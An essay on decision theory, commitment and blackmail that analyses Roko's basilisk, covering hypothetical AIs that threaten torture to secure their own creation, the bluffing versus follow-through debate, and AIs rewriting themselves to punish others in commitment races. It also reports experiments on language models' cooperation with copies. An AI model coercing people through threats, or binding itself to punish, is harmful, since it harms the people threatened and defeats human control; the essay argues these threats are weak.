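Derek Parfit (1984) had reached much the same position in *Reasons and Persons*, using a case involving torture that he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he hoards his gold. Unless the robber has the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one, and the police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man hands over the gold, the robber might well kill the whole family before leaving, because they could describe his car to the police. But if the man ignores him, the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious.

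The man remembers reading Schelling and drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries, "This is agony. So please go on."

The robber can now do nothing to get the safe open, so he can only flee. Threats and torture work by giving the victim a reason to comply, and this victim no longer responds to reasons. The victim also seems unlikely to note down the robber's licence plate number, so the robber has less reason to kill him.

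Parfit concludes that the man was rational to make himself irrational, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in one's interests. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the robbery to test this view. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to do anything afterwards to convince him. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. By Gauthier's standard these acts are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

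Parfit's other case is closer to blackmail. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the bomber can see that he has changed. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks the former slave was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, because he knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one.

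Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replied with a version in which the disposition had once saved the man's life, so acquiring it had been worthwhile overall. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed on the beach, yet Gauthier's revised view still implies that the man should die for the coconut.

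This is a strong argument against anyone who infers that refusing is rational merely because refusers do better. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a further claim, that the target's choice and the threatener's forecast are outputs of the same procedure. They could say that the output "refuse" also deterred the bomber on all the days when he remembered that the man would refuse. Parfit could answer that those days are past, and the man's decision about the coconut can't change them.

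### One general commitment

Parfit's man still acts while the drug is working. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz thinks that people who have truly bound themselves don't decide anything when the time comes, because they have turned their later selves into automatons that carry out the plan. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind itself in this way. Such an agent might well refuse a threat, but it would not have rationally chosen to refuse at that moment.

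People can't foresee every threat they will face, but they might be able to bind themselves once, for all cases. Elias Schmied proposes this as a way to end the dispute in a post of July 8, 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Schmied argues that everyone agrees it would be good to bind oneself beforehand to refuse a blackmailer who predicts well, and therefore suggests a single "great commitment" to do, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. Someone who makes this commitment will act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to claim that these acts are rational or that choices can change the past. Schmied would leave the study of which choices are rational to decision theory, and use "commitment theory" for the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

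The label is recent, but Schmied says very little of the theory is original. Schwarz's post on binding already lists several related theories, including Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and a "cohesive" theory that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010.

Causal decision theorists can accept the proposal without giving up much, since they already agree that binding oneself in advance can be rational. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented under Schmied's post that causal decision theory correctly identifies the rational act and functional decision theory correctly identifies the rational algorithm, but that the rational algorithm does not always output the rational act.

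But Yudkowsky does not accept the proposal as a description of his theory, and commented that it rests on common misunderstandings. Schmied does not fully accept it either. He thinks that refusing really is the correct act, and that commitment theory "ultimately fails because no one can actually avoid metaphysics". *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his series of posts, calls commitment theory a starting point for discussion. The proposal has therefore not settled the old disagreement about whether refusing is rational. The two theories also differ in practice. Under functional decision theory, someone who has never committed to anything should refuse, whereas commitment theory gives her no reason to refuse until she has made the commitment.

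Schwarz's post on binding gives a reason to doubt that any particular version of the great commitment is "tautologically good", which is how Schmied describes the commitment itself. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second one, which visibly holds $1,000. People who have bound themselves to leave the $1,000 get the million. In a variant that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone now takes both, but those who had bound themselves to leave the $1,000 in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000.

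A commenter replied that people judge one another's trustworthiness every day, while predictors who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, but nobody has comparable experience of future AIs. Schmied's commitment avoids the objection by leaving open which actions it requires. It is good by definition, but people can't work out what it requires without some idea of which predictors they are likely to meet.

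### What people can bind themselves to do

Schmied thinks that people can make the great commitment just by seeing the point of it, and compares it to telling oneself at night to get up early. Several readers had doubts. One was willing to lose a few hundred dollars or more to honour what a past self would have wanted, but not to burn to death, and wrote, "I can't precommit that hard." Another expected that anyone facing imminent death would dismiss the argument as sophistry. A good predictor would take such limits into account. A commitment deters a threatener only if he expects it to hold, so someone whose resolve gives way at a certain point can still be moved by worse threats.

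Philosophers also disagree about whether such resolve can be rational. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou examines arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. Some rest on the idea that it can be rational not to reconsider. According to others, she should evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single actions, and then act in line with one that benefits her.

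A person's beliefs about rationality may affect what she can resolve to do. In discussing nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued that people who thought retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. Parfit thought this too strong as a general rule, but he allowed that such people might need drugs or hypnosis to form the intention, whereas people who thought retaliation rational might simply decide to retaliate. He had suggested in 1984 that a hypnotist who changed someone's beliefs about rationality would also have to make her forget the visit, because she could not keep a belief that she remembered acquiring only because it was useful. People who are convinced of functional decision theory may therefore find it easier than others to commit to refusing blackmail, whether or not the theory is correct.

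Pride can protect a person from blackmail without any theory. Schwarz points out that a blackmailer's target may be so proud that he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit. Given what he cares about, refusing is then the rational choice even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows him will leave him alone. This has the same drawback as Pruss's robot, since few people are proud enough to prefer torture to giving away some money.

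Reputation gives people a reason to refuse one threat if they expect others, which is why Schwarz stipulates that his $1 case will never recur. Someone worried about a single future AI would get little reason to refuse from this, although she might be embarrassed to give in after telling her friends she wouldn't. Outside enforcement is more dependable because it doesn't rely on willpower. A fine like the one in Schelling's bet would be far too small to matter next to torture, so the arrangement would have to make compliance impossible, as the robbery victim's drug did. Someone could lock her savings in a trust that is barred from funding AI research, but she could still offer her labor.

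In one respect, though, Roko's threat is much easier to refuse than the robber's. The man with the safe has to hold out while someone is torturing him, whereas Roko's reader only has to withstand worry, because the AI does not exist yet and nobody is hurting her. To refuse, she only has to go on spending her money as she would have done anyway. By the time the AI could torture her, it would be too late for her to help create it, so she could not give in under the pain.

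### Committing after reading the argument

Some people who take Roko's argument seriously worry that they are too late to commit to ignoring the threat, because they understood it before they heard that they should commit. They fear that a future AI will regard them as people who would have given in.

In the retro blackmail case, a program can be too late. Even a causal program has reason to be bound to refuse before the researcher copies its code, because he would then see from the copy that it refuses. Once he has the copy, it has no reason to change.

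Commitment theory has the same problem. Suppose the researcher's copy of a causal program dates from Monday, and the program makes the great commitment on Tuesday. The program has good reason to commit for the sake of future predictions, but no reason to cover a prediction based on Monday's copy, so it will still pay this researcher. For a functional program, the date of the copy doesn't matter. Yudkowsky raised this objection under Schmied's post, writing that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent who makes a grand commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT", which differs from a functional decision theorist and loses every race to commit first. Schmied answered that humans hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough before they commit for it to matter.

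The order of events in Roko's story also favours the reader. The researcher had his copy before the program could change, but Roko's AI does not exist yet and has copied nobody. If it ever tries to work out what a person living now would have done, its evidence can include what she did after reading the argument. A commitment she makes the next day can still causally affect the AI's prediction, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it too. She would be too late only if the AI relied entirely on records from before she had heard of it, and it is hard to see why it would ignore later evidence of whether she gave in.

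Someone who never manages to commit in advance can still refuse to act on the threat. A functional decision theorist refuses even after the blackmailer's letter arrives, whether or not she vowed to beforehand. A causal decision theorist should comply only if she has good reason to think that the AI would punish her for refusing and spare her for helping, and that being spared is worth what she would give up to help. Having once been frightened by the argument is not evidence for any of this.

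## The case that the threat is empty whether or not anyone commits

Some writers think that Roko's readers don't need to commit to anything. They think the AI would have no reason to punish even someone who has made no commitment and would give in if she believed the threat.

### Punishment cannot change the past

Once the AI exists, the people it might punish have already helped it or failed to, so torturing them would gain it nothing. In a 2014 statement on Reddit, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. Like Bob in the story of Alice and Bob, an AI that followed causal decision theory would leave them alone. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself to punish them. A causal agent may well rewrite itself to carry out threats, because this can influence people who have yet to choose. But as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, it sees no benefit in extending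 those threats to choices people made before the rewrite.

But the AI might follow some other decision theory, as Yudkowsky accepted in the same statement. Many people doubt that rational agents must always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky noted that most of their objections, applied to blackmail, also count against the idea that punishing after the fact is pointless. An updateless AI would look for the policy that makes it most likely to exist, or to exist soon, and follow it even after coming into existence.

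This mirrors the case for refusing. A functional decision theorist who refuses to pay after receiving the blackmailer's letter risks a million dollars for the sake of a prediction someone has already made. An AI that tortures a person who refused decades earlier would be accepting a loss, probably a much smaller one, for the same kind of reason. Anyone who defends refusal in this way can't dismiss the AI's follow-through just because it comes too late.

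Which decision theory a future AI follows may depend on how people train it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, in games where the model played against copies of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and averages about −0.07 points, while each defector meets 8 and averages about 1.07. The training therefore strengthens defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

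After 70 steps of this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. The number of answers that called cooperation with a twin irrational rose from 0 of 20 to 18 of 20. On a test of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

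They also asked two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which theory they preferred. Both chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. So we can't assume that a future AI will reason causally and see no point in punishing past choices. But a preference for functional decision theory does not imply a policy of torture. A policy-based AI would adopt that policy only if it gained something by doing so, and there is a reason to think it would gain nothing.

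### The AI would do better to bluff

Yudkowsky's second obstacle in 2014 was that an AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than carry it out. He compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player does best by convincing the other player that she will cooperate and then defecting. In the basilisk's case, defecting means torturing nobody, since the AI keeps whatever help the frightened people gave and avoids the effort of punishing anyone.

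Suppose that 1,000 people have read Roko's argument. Forty of them are frightened enough to help the AI, and they would help whether it was going to punish refusers or was only bluffing, because they can't tell the difference. The other 960 would ignore the argument either way. Really punishing refusers would therefore get the AI the same 40 helpers as bluffing, but it would also have to torture 960 people. A policy-based AI would compare the two policies and bluff, just as a causal one would.

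Now suppose that one of the 960 understands the AI so well that she would help if it was really going to punish and refuse if it was bluffing. Punishing then brings in one more helper but means torturing the other 959 people. This is worthwhile if the AI gains more from her help than it loses by carrying out the 959 punishments. The AI's reason to follow through therefore depends on how much people's behavior is affected by whether it really would, not on how many people are afraid of it.

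Yudkowsky thought nobody meets this condition. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might manage to trust each other in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by being understood. The target of a threat has no such incentive, since learning to tell a real threat from a bluff would only give the blackmailer a reason to make the threat real. This also helps explain his angry comment in 2010 telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive.

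Yudkowsky's case is incomplete by his own account. He said there were further obstacles but he wouldn't describe them, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had mentioned. Because those further obstacles are unstated, a reader can't give them much weight.

The second obstacle came up again in a later LessWrong discussion, started by a user who was worried about the basilisk and wanted one clear reason to stop. A commenter repeated Yudkowsky's point and added that someone who has thought about the AI only in words, without working through any mathematics or particular design, isn't close to being able to tell a bluff from a real threat. The AI would know this. The user answered that a detailed model might not be necessary. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give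 up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, a person might predict that a superintelligent AI would want to exist and would use whatever means worked.

The Stockfish analogy is not enough to support the user's argument. Knowing the AI's goals does not help the target tell whether it is bluffing or will punish, because its goals would be the same either way. If anything, an AI that values its resources as Stockfish values its queen will avoid using them on torture.

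A better version of the reply is that if a short, correct piece of reasoning leads from "I want to exist" to "I should punish those who did not help", both a human and the AI could find it. The human's expectation would then depend on the AI's policy in the way that one calculator's answer depends on another's when both do the same sum, even if she knew nothing about the AI's design. But the reasoning would have to be correct, including the part that deals with bluffing, and nobody has produced it. If a person concludes "it will punish me" by mistake, her expectation does not depend on the AI's policy, so it gives the AI no reason to punish her.

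Torture might also use so few of a superintelligent AI's resources that even a very slight dependence would make it worthwhile. The commenter recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether the AI could really be sure of this to odds of about 1 in 10^24. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, answered, "Flatly: yes." He may be right, but that is extreme confidence about the reasoning of a system that doesn't exist, and the commenter gave no calculation to support it.

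The AI could also use fewer resources by punishing only sometimes. One LessWrong post that defends the basilisk suggests that it might torture people in only a small, randomly chosen share of the possible worlds in which it exists. A severe enough punishment might still frighten people at low odds. But punishing rarely doesn't help the target distinguish a rare punishment from none, so the AI would still do as well by bluffing.

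### What language models can tell about one another

Existing AI systems offer some evidence on how agents behave when they have to guess at each other's reasoning. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) considers agents that cannot communicate and whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. Commenting on other researchers' work, Chan distinguishes a language model's inclination to cooperate with others that reason as it does from its ability to judge how another model will reason. Some recent models have this inclination, which seems to help them cooperate with identical copies. Cooperating with a different model also requires judging its reasoning correctly, which may take quite advanced abilities. A model that merely assumes others reason as it does can be exploited, and Chan cites some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

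In the basilisk case, too, Roko's reader may be willing to act on a prediction of the AI without being able to predict it accurately. If she assumes that the AI will reason as she imagines, a bluffing AI can take advantage of her.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them. At a stated similarity of 80 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes calculated that cooperating would earn it 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At other times it reasoned that both players would see that defecting was better whatever the other did, so it defected. It sometimes defected even when the stated similarity was 100 percent.

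The calculations fit a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If similarity is the chance that both players make the same choice, a similarity of 60 percent would make cooperating worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. Yet one model in the study cooperated at 60 percent because it took the figure to mean that its own choice had 60 percent influence over the other player's, which makes cooperating worth slightly more. So even a player who knew exactly what the other had been told would have trouble predicting its move.

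Whether a model cooperates seems to depend less on whether the other agent is a copy of it than on whether it believes their choices are linked. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* examined more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that a model cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices it took to be linked to its own as with a copy of itself. The same instruction to be rational pushed different families of models in opposite directions. Even so, after observing a model in only 5 to 10 situations, the researchers' method accounted for about half of the variation in its behavior in new ones (an average R² of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect).

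This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict existing AI systems, but it gives little support to the basilisk. The researchers could watch the models make choices, and in the similarity experiments the models were told how alike they were. Roko's reader has never seen the future AI decide anything, and no one can tell her how its reasoning relates to hers. The studies do count against the claim that agents can never coordinate without communicating. They also don't rule out that later AI systems could threaten one another in this way, since two such systems might be able to inspect or test each other.

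### Rival AIs with opposite demands

Even if some AI would punish people, its threat can work only if the target knows what it wants. In the worried user's discussion, another participant imagined two AIs that hate each other, one that will torture anyone who did not help create it and another that will torture anyone who helped the first. A person who knows only that both are possible can't make herself safe by helping.

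The two best-known versions of the basilisk partly conflict. Roko's AI wants people to give their disposable income to reducing existential risk, while the AI in most retellings wants people to build it as fast as they can. Someone who paid for a campaign to slow down AI development might obey the first AI while defying the second.

The worried user replied that the possible demands are not equally likely. Almost any AI with goals will find it useful to exist, so "help to create me" is a natural demand, and many more people have heard of it than of its opposite. This makes it a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The user also suggested that the AIs humanity might create could act together, since all of them would gain if people felt pressured to build one.

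The other participant accepted that the demand stands out to frightened people but doubted that this has much influence on which AI gets built. The possible AIs would also struggle to form a common front, because helping to create one makes the others less likely. They may differ from one another as much as they differ from an AI that cares about people, and they would have no obvious reason to share the proceeds. The user then proposed that an AI might regard a slightly altered version of itself as much the same being. The other participant answered that, in that case, a person who can only alter the AI slightly has almost nothing to offer it, so threatening her would be pointless.

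In 2010, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI built to help humanity would probably act to cancel out whatever a blackmailer hoped to gain. The post that defends the basilisk concedes that a hostile AI might refrain from torturing humans if a friendlier AI's objections would leave it with even a millionth less territory than it could otherwise control. The post replies that such AIs may be too far apart ever to meet, or that the hostile ones may greatly outnumber the friendly ones, though nobody has evidence about either.

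If helping an AI lowers one risk of torture and raises another, the two changes will rarely cancel exactly. A small difference will usually remain, and someone defending the threat could say that this difference is enough. But rival AIs make the benefit of helping much smaller than the probability of the first AI would suggest, and they leave the target unsure whether helping raises or lowers the overall risk.

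### The possibility of being a simulated copy

Another version of the threat would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to comply. The target might herself be a simulation that someone is running to punish her if she refuses. Her refusal would then cause her own future torture.

The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* develops this version. In it, the reader considers whether she should do everything she can to create simulated observers who are considering the same question and will suffer horribly if they answer no. If she answers no, she may be one of those observers, created by somebody who answered yes.

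The post then argues that she probably is one, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason as if they were a random member of the group of all observers like them. The post compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 has ever asked the question. On the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all asking it. The probability that a random observer is asking the question is 0.0001 on the first hypothesis and almost 1 on the second. Her asking it therefore multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 10,000.

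How much this matters depends on her starting odds. If she first gave the second hypothesis a chance of one in a million, she should now give it about 1 percent. If she first gave it one in 10,000, she should now think it about as likely as not.

The post questions this calculation. On another view, which it takes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, exactly one observer is the person asking the question under either hypothesis, so the fact that she is asking it is no evidence for either one. Philosophers disagree about which view is right. The post also acknowledges that the reasoning behind the calculation would favor any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly her thoughts, and could even lead her to conclude that no other minds exist.

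That admission damages the argument more than the post allows. On a third hypothesis, somebody has filled the universe with observers asking the question and will torture the ones who answer *yes*. Her evidence multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by 10,000 too. So the calculation may raise the chance that she is in a simulation, but it can't show which answer the simulator will punish. A commenter made a similar point by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. One can easily imagine many beings who might bring her back and punish her for failing to pursue their goals.

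The same commenter questioned who would have a reason to run the simulations. An agent that took the argument seriously would worry about its own simulators, and tormenting people who died long ago would not obviously please them. It would do so only if it feared that its simulators would punish it for refusing, and they in turn would need to fear simulators of their own. The chain must stop somewhere, at the latest when the universe can no longer support computation. The last agent in the chain has nobody to fear and so no reason to punish, and the agent before it can work this out and has no reason to punish either.

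The AI again has an incentive to bluff. A simulated person cannot help to create it, because her money and labor are simulated too. If the AI simulates people at all, it does so to influence real people, who must believe that they might be simulated. But a real person living before the AI exists can't check how many simulations it will run, so her belief would have the same effect if it ran none. Other kinds of simulation may also be more common than the blackmailer's. A participant in the worried user's discussion argued that beings who like humans would have reason to simulate many of them in good conditions, whereas a blackmailer would prefer to use its resources for something else.

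The post's discussion also mentions a counter-threat that Rolf Nelson originally suggested. People could commit to creating thousands of AIs that simulate the whole situation and punish any AI that tortures a simulated person. A hostile AI would then have to wonder whether it was in a simulation itself. The author thought the counter-threat might deter such an AI, but objected that carrying it out would mean creating intelligent beings in order to punish them, which is close to what the hostile AI is accused of.

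In the last section, dxu used the idea that a blackmailed woman might be a simulation to argue for refusing. In dxu's case, the blackmailer runs the simulation to find out what the real woman would do, so her refusal inside it protects the real one. In this case, the punishment takes place inside the simulation. Someone who thinks she may be simulated therefore can't use that possibility to decide what to do unless she knows the simulation's purpose, and neither version gives her a way to find out.

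### Whether a tiny chance of torture is enough

None of these objections shows that the chance of punishment is zero. The worried user made this point repeatedly, writing that even a 1 percent chance of torture was nothing to be complacent about.

In his analysis of blackmail, Ellsberg defined the critical risk as the highest chance of punishment that a victim would accept rather than comply. If *c* is again what she loses by meeting the demand and *L* is what she loses if punished, the critical risk is *c*/*L*. She should yield only if *p*, the chance that the threatener follows through, is higher than that. For the mayor, the critical risk is 10 percent.

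A future AI might threaten something far worse. If the torture would be a million times as bad as helping the AI, the critical risk is one in a million, and the objections above might still leave a higher chance than that. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a superintelligent AI will exist and be able to identify and torture her, a one in ten chance that it would follow a policy-based theory, and a one in 1,000 chance that it would punish people when it could bluff. These illustrative figures multiply to one in 100,000, which is ten times the critical risk, so ordinary skepticism is not enough to justify refusing if the threatened punishment is bad enough.

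The calculation should instead use *p* for the amount by which helping would *reduce* her chance of being tortured. If a cruel AI would torture her whatever she did, that risk gives her no reason to help. The same goes for the worried user's 1 percent, unless helping would remove most of it. Suppose her chance of torture is 3 in a million if she refuses and 2.5 in a million if she helps, because rival AIs might punish her for helping and the first AI might torture her anyway. The difference is one in two million, half the critical risk, so she should refuse.

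Even so, someone who tells the story can make the torture worse until the critical risk falls below any given probability. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007, three years before Roko's post, and named it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. He is almost certainly lying. But a person who multiplies the number of victims by the probability that the stranger is telling the truth will pay if the number grows faster than the probability shrinks. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

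The comparison holds in the most important respect, because in both cases someone can raise the stakes without giving any new reason to believe the threat. The mugger can name a bigger number, and a person retelling the basilisk can imagine a longer torture. Anyone who gives in on such grounds can be made to give in again by the next person with a worse story. If she tries to weigh every such story at once, her expected losses may not add up to a definite figure.

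In other respects the basilisk is harder to dismiss than the mugger. The mugger's powers are magic, whereas many experts expect superintelligent AI, and it would arise on the same planet as the people it threatened, perhaps within their lifetimes. Its demand is also less arbitrary, since wanting to exist is a common goal. One commenter in the worried user's discussion put the number of agents one could conceivably deal with at 10^100 or more, and concluded that none of them was worth a moment's thought. This is too hasty, because it treats an AI that people are trying to build as no more likely than any other imaginable being.

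Some of the standard answers to the mugger also work less well here. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving a very low probability to any hypothesis on which one person can decide the fate of vast numbers of others. That helps against a mugger who threatens a multitude, but the basilisk threatens the reader herself. Another answer is that there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be. If so, the critical risk cannot fall to zero, but it may still be very small, and the reader still has to estimate a tiny probability about a hypothetical AI.

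Another difference between the mugger and the AI favors refusing. The chance that the mugger has magic powers does not depend on how people respond to him, while the AI's reason to punish depends entirely on how people respond to it. A person who helps because she can't accept even a tiny risk would have helped a bluffing AI just as readily. Since the AI would get her help without carrying out its threat, her fear gives it no reason to torture anyone.

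## The case that a commitment to refuse can be countered

A threatener can commit to carrying out his threat before his target commits to refusing, and she then has to adapt to him. People who advise refusing blackmail usually assume that the threatener will adapt to his target and give up if she is sure to refuse.

### The crime boss's hypnosis

Suppose the anti-blackmail hypnosis works so well that every new mayor has it on her first day in office. A newly elected mayor knows that the local crime boss has evidence against her, but she isn't worried, because she has an appointment with the hypnotist. That evening the boss sends her a video of his own session, in which the hypnotist implants the suggestion to blackmail the new mayor, and to expose her if she refuses, even if she has been hypnotized by then.

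The boss can no longer leave her alone, so the outcome in which both get 0 is no longer possible. With the payoffs used earlier, she loses 10 if she yields and 100 if she refuses, so yielding is now her better choice. Keeping her appointment with the hypnotist would only lock her into the worse outcome. If she had gone a day earlier and the boss had known, he would have left her alone.

The boss can reasonably take a much bigger risk than the mayor in this contest, because he loses so little by exposing her. Suppose the mayor doesn't know whether the boss has bound himself. If he hasn't, hypnosis saves her the 10 she would otherwise pay. If he has, she loses 100 instead of 10. She should therefore be hypnotized only if she thinks the chance that he is already bound is below 10 percent. If the boss does nothing, she will be hypnotized and he will get nothing. Binding himself gains him 20 if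 his video reaches her while she is still free to yield, and loses him 1 if it comes too late. He should therefore bind himself unless he is more than 20/21 sure, or about 95 percent, that she was hypnotized first.

The mayor might defend herself by never opening videos from criminals. If the boss knew this, he would have no reason to record one. But he could have bound himself earlier to blackmail mayors who don't open their mail, and she could have bound herself before that. Updateless agents face the same regress. The mayor can act as if she had resolved in advance to ignore commitments like the boss's, and the boss can act as if he had resolved in advance to ignore resolutions like hers.

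### Two programs that read each other

Both sides can be modeled as short programs that can read each other's code before answering. The boss's program outputs "threaten" or "leave alone", and the mayor's outputs "yield" or "refuse". The last column gives the mayor's payoff first.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten only if she would yield | Refuse a boss who checks first, yield to one who threatens regardless | No threat | 0, 0 |
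| Threaten regardless | The same | She yields | −10, 20 |
| Threaten regardless | Refuse regardless | He exposes her | −100, −1 |
| Run her program, then decide | Run his program, then decide | Neither program ever answers | None |

The mayor's program in the first two rows deters a boss who adapts to her and limits her losses against one who doesn't. But a boss who reads it will see that he should stop adapting, because the way she limits her losses makes the second row attractive to him.

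In the last row, his program runs hers, which runs his, and so on without end. The same problem can arise without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper's solution is to make each commitment depend on the wording of the other side's commitment instead of on the resulting price.

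Programmers can also prevent endless simulation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use programs that search for a proof of what the other will do, up to a fixed proof length. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that still simulate each other but are designed to halt when they do. But halting does not settle who gives way, because a program whose search finds nothing still needs an instruction for that case. If the boss's instruction is to threaten and the mayor's is to refuse, two failed searches lead to the outcome in the third row.

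Nothing in the logic identifies one of these programs as the blackmailer's, because the outputs are just labels. If someone could prove from the logic alone that a commitment to refuse always defeats a commitment to threaten, the same proof with the labels swapped would show the opposite. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that an agent can always do as well as a rock, which nobody bothers to threaten. The boss can also be as unresponsive as a rock, and then the mayor can't end the threat by refusing. Any advantage for one side has to come from the details of the situation, such as what each loses in a clash and which of them knows about the other's commitment.

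### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, generalizes the boss's trick. It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone else's bad behavior created their options. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, each gains by committing itself before it learns what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

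One agent moves first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier by the clock. Kokotajlo describes agents' choices as "cravenly submissive to the commitments they've learned about" by then. If a mayor goes to the hypnotist in January and a boss binds himself in March without having heard of it, neither has moved first, and they will clash. An agent can also learn about a commitment by predicting it. If it adapts today to what another agent will be bound to do next year, the other has moved first although it acts later.

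This puts pressure on agents to stop thinking early, because the longer an agent thinks about its opponents, the more likely it is to discover a commitment that it will then feel obliged to accommodate. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. Agents of this kind therefore have a reason to do it as soon as possible, when they know least.

In his worked example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Each regards a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they measure fairness by different standard formulas, which don't always agree. Many years later they meet, each makes what it considers a reasonable request, and they are locked into war, even though neither is a blackmailer. Much of the damage comes from the commitment to punish. If they had committed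 only to refusing unfair demands, they would have failed to make a deal, which is bad, but neither would have had to attack the other.

One objection is that such capable systems would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would like to think longer but can't risk it, because whoever commits early gets the benefit of doing so, while the benefit of thinking is shared. Another objection is that people seldom fight destructive wars over threats, so AI systems may not either. He answers that an AI can bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to make commitments she couldn't break. He resolved to be updateless when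 he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really do it.

The argument applies to agents that are cowards in his sense, and it is an open question how many advanced AI systems would be. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he does not expect them by default or claim to be certain that the problem is big.

### Agents that choose policies can still clash

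Updateless agents might seem immune to these problems. An updateless agent doesn't adapt to a commitment just because it has learned of it, so it doesn't need to avoid information. Whatever it learns, it can still respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

The difficulty is deciding what the earlier self would have wanted. An agent that lets its behavior depend on the other side's commitment can choose the best response to it, but the other side can exploit this. Ignoring the commitment prevents that exploitation, but may lead to a damaging conflict if neither side backs down. Which is better depends on what kind of opponent the agent expects, and an updateless agent judges this by the beliefs it started with. It can't avoid the problem by first learning about the opponent and then deciding whether to use what it has learned, since that decision would itself depend on the opponent.

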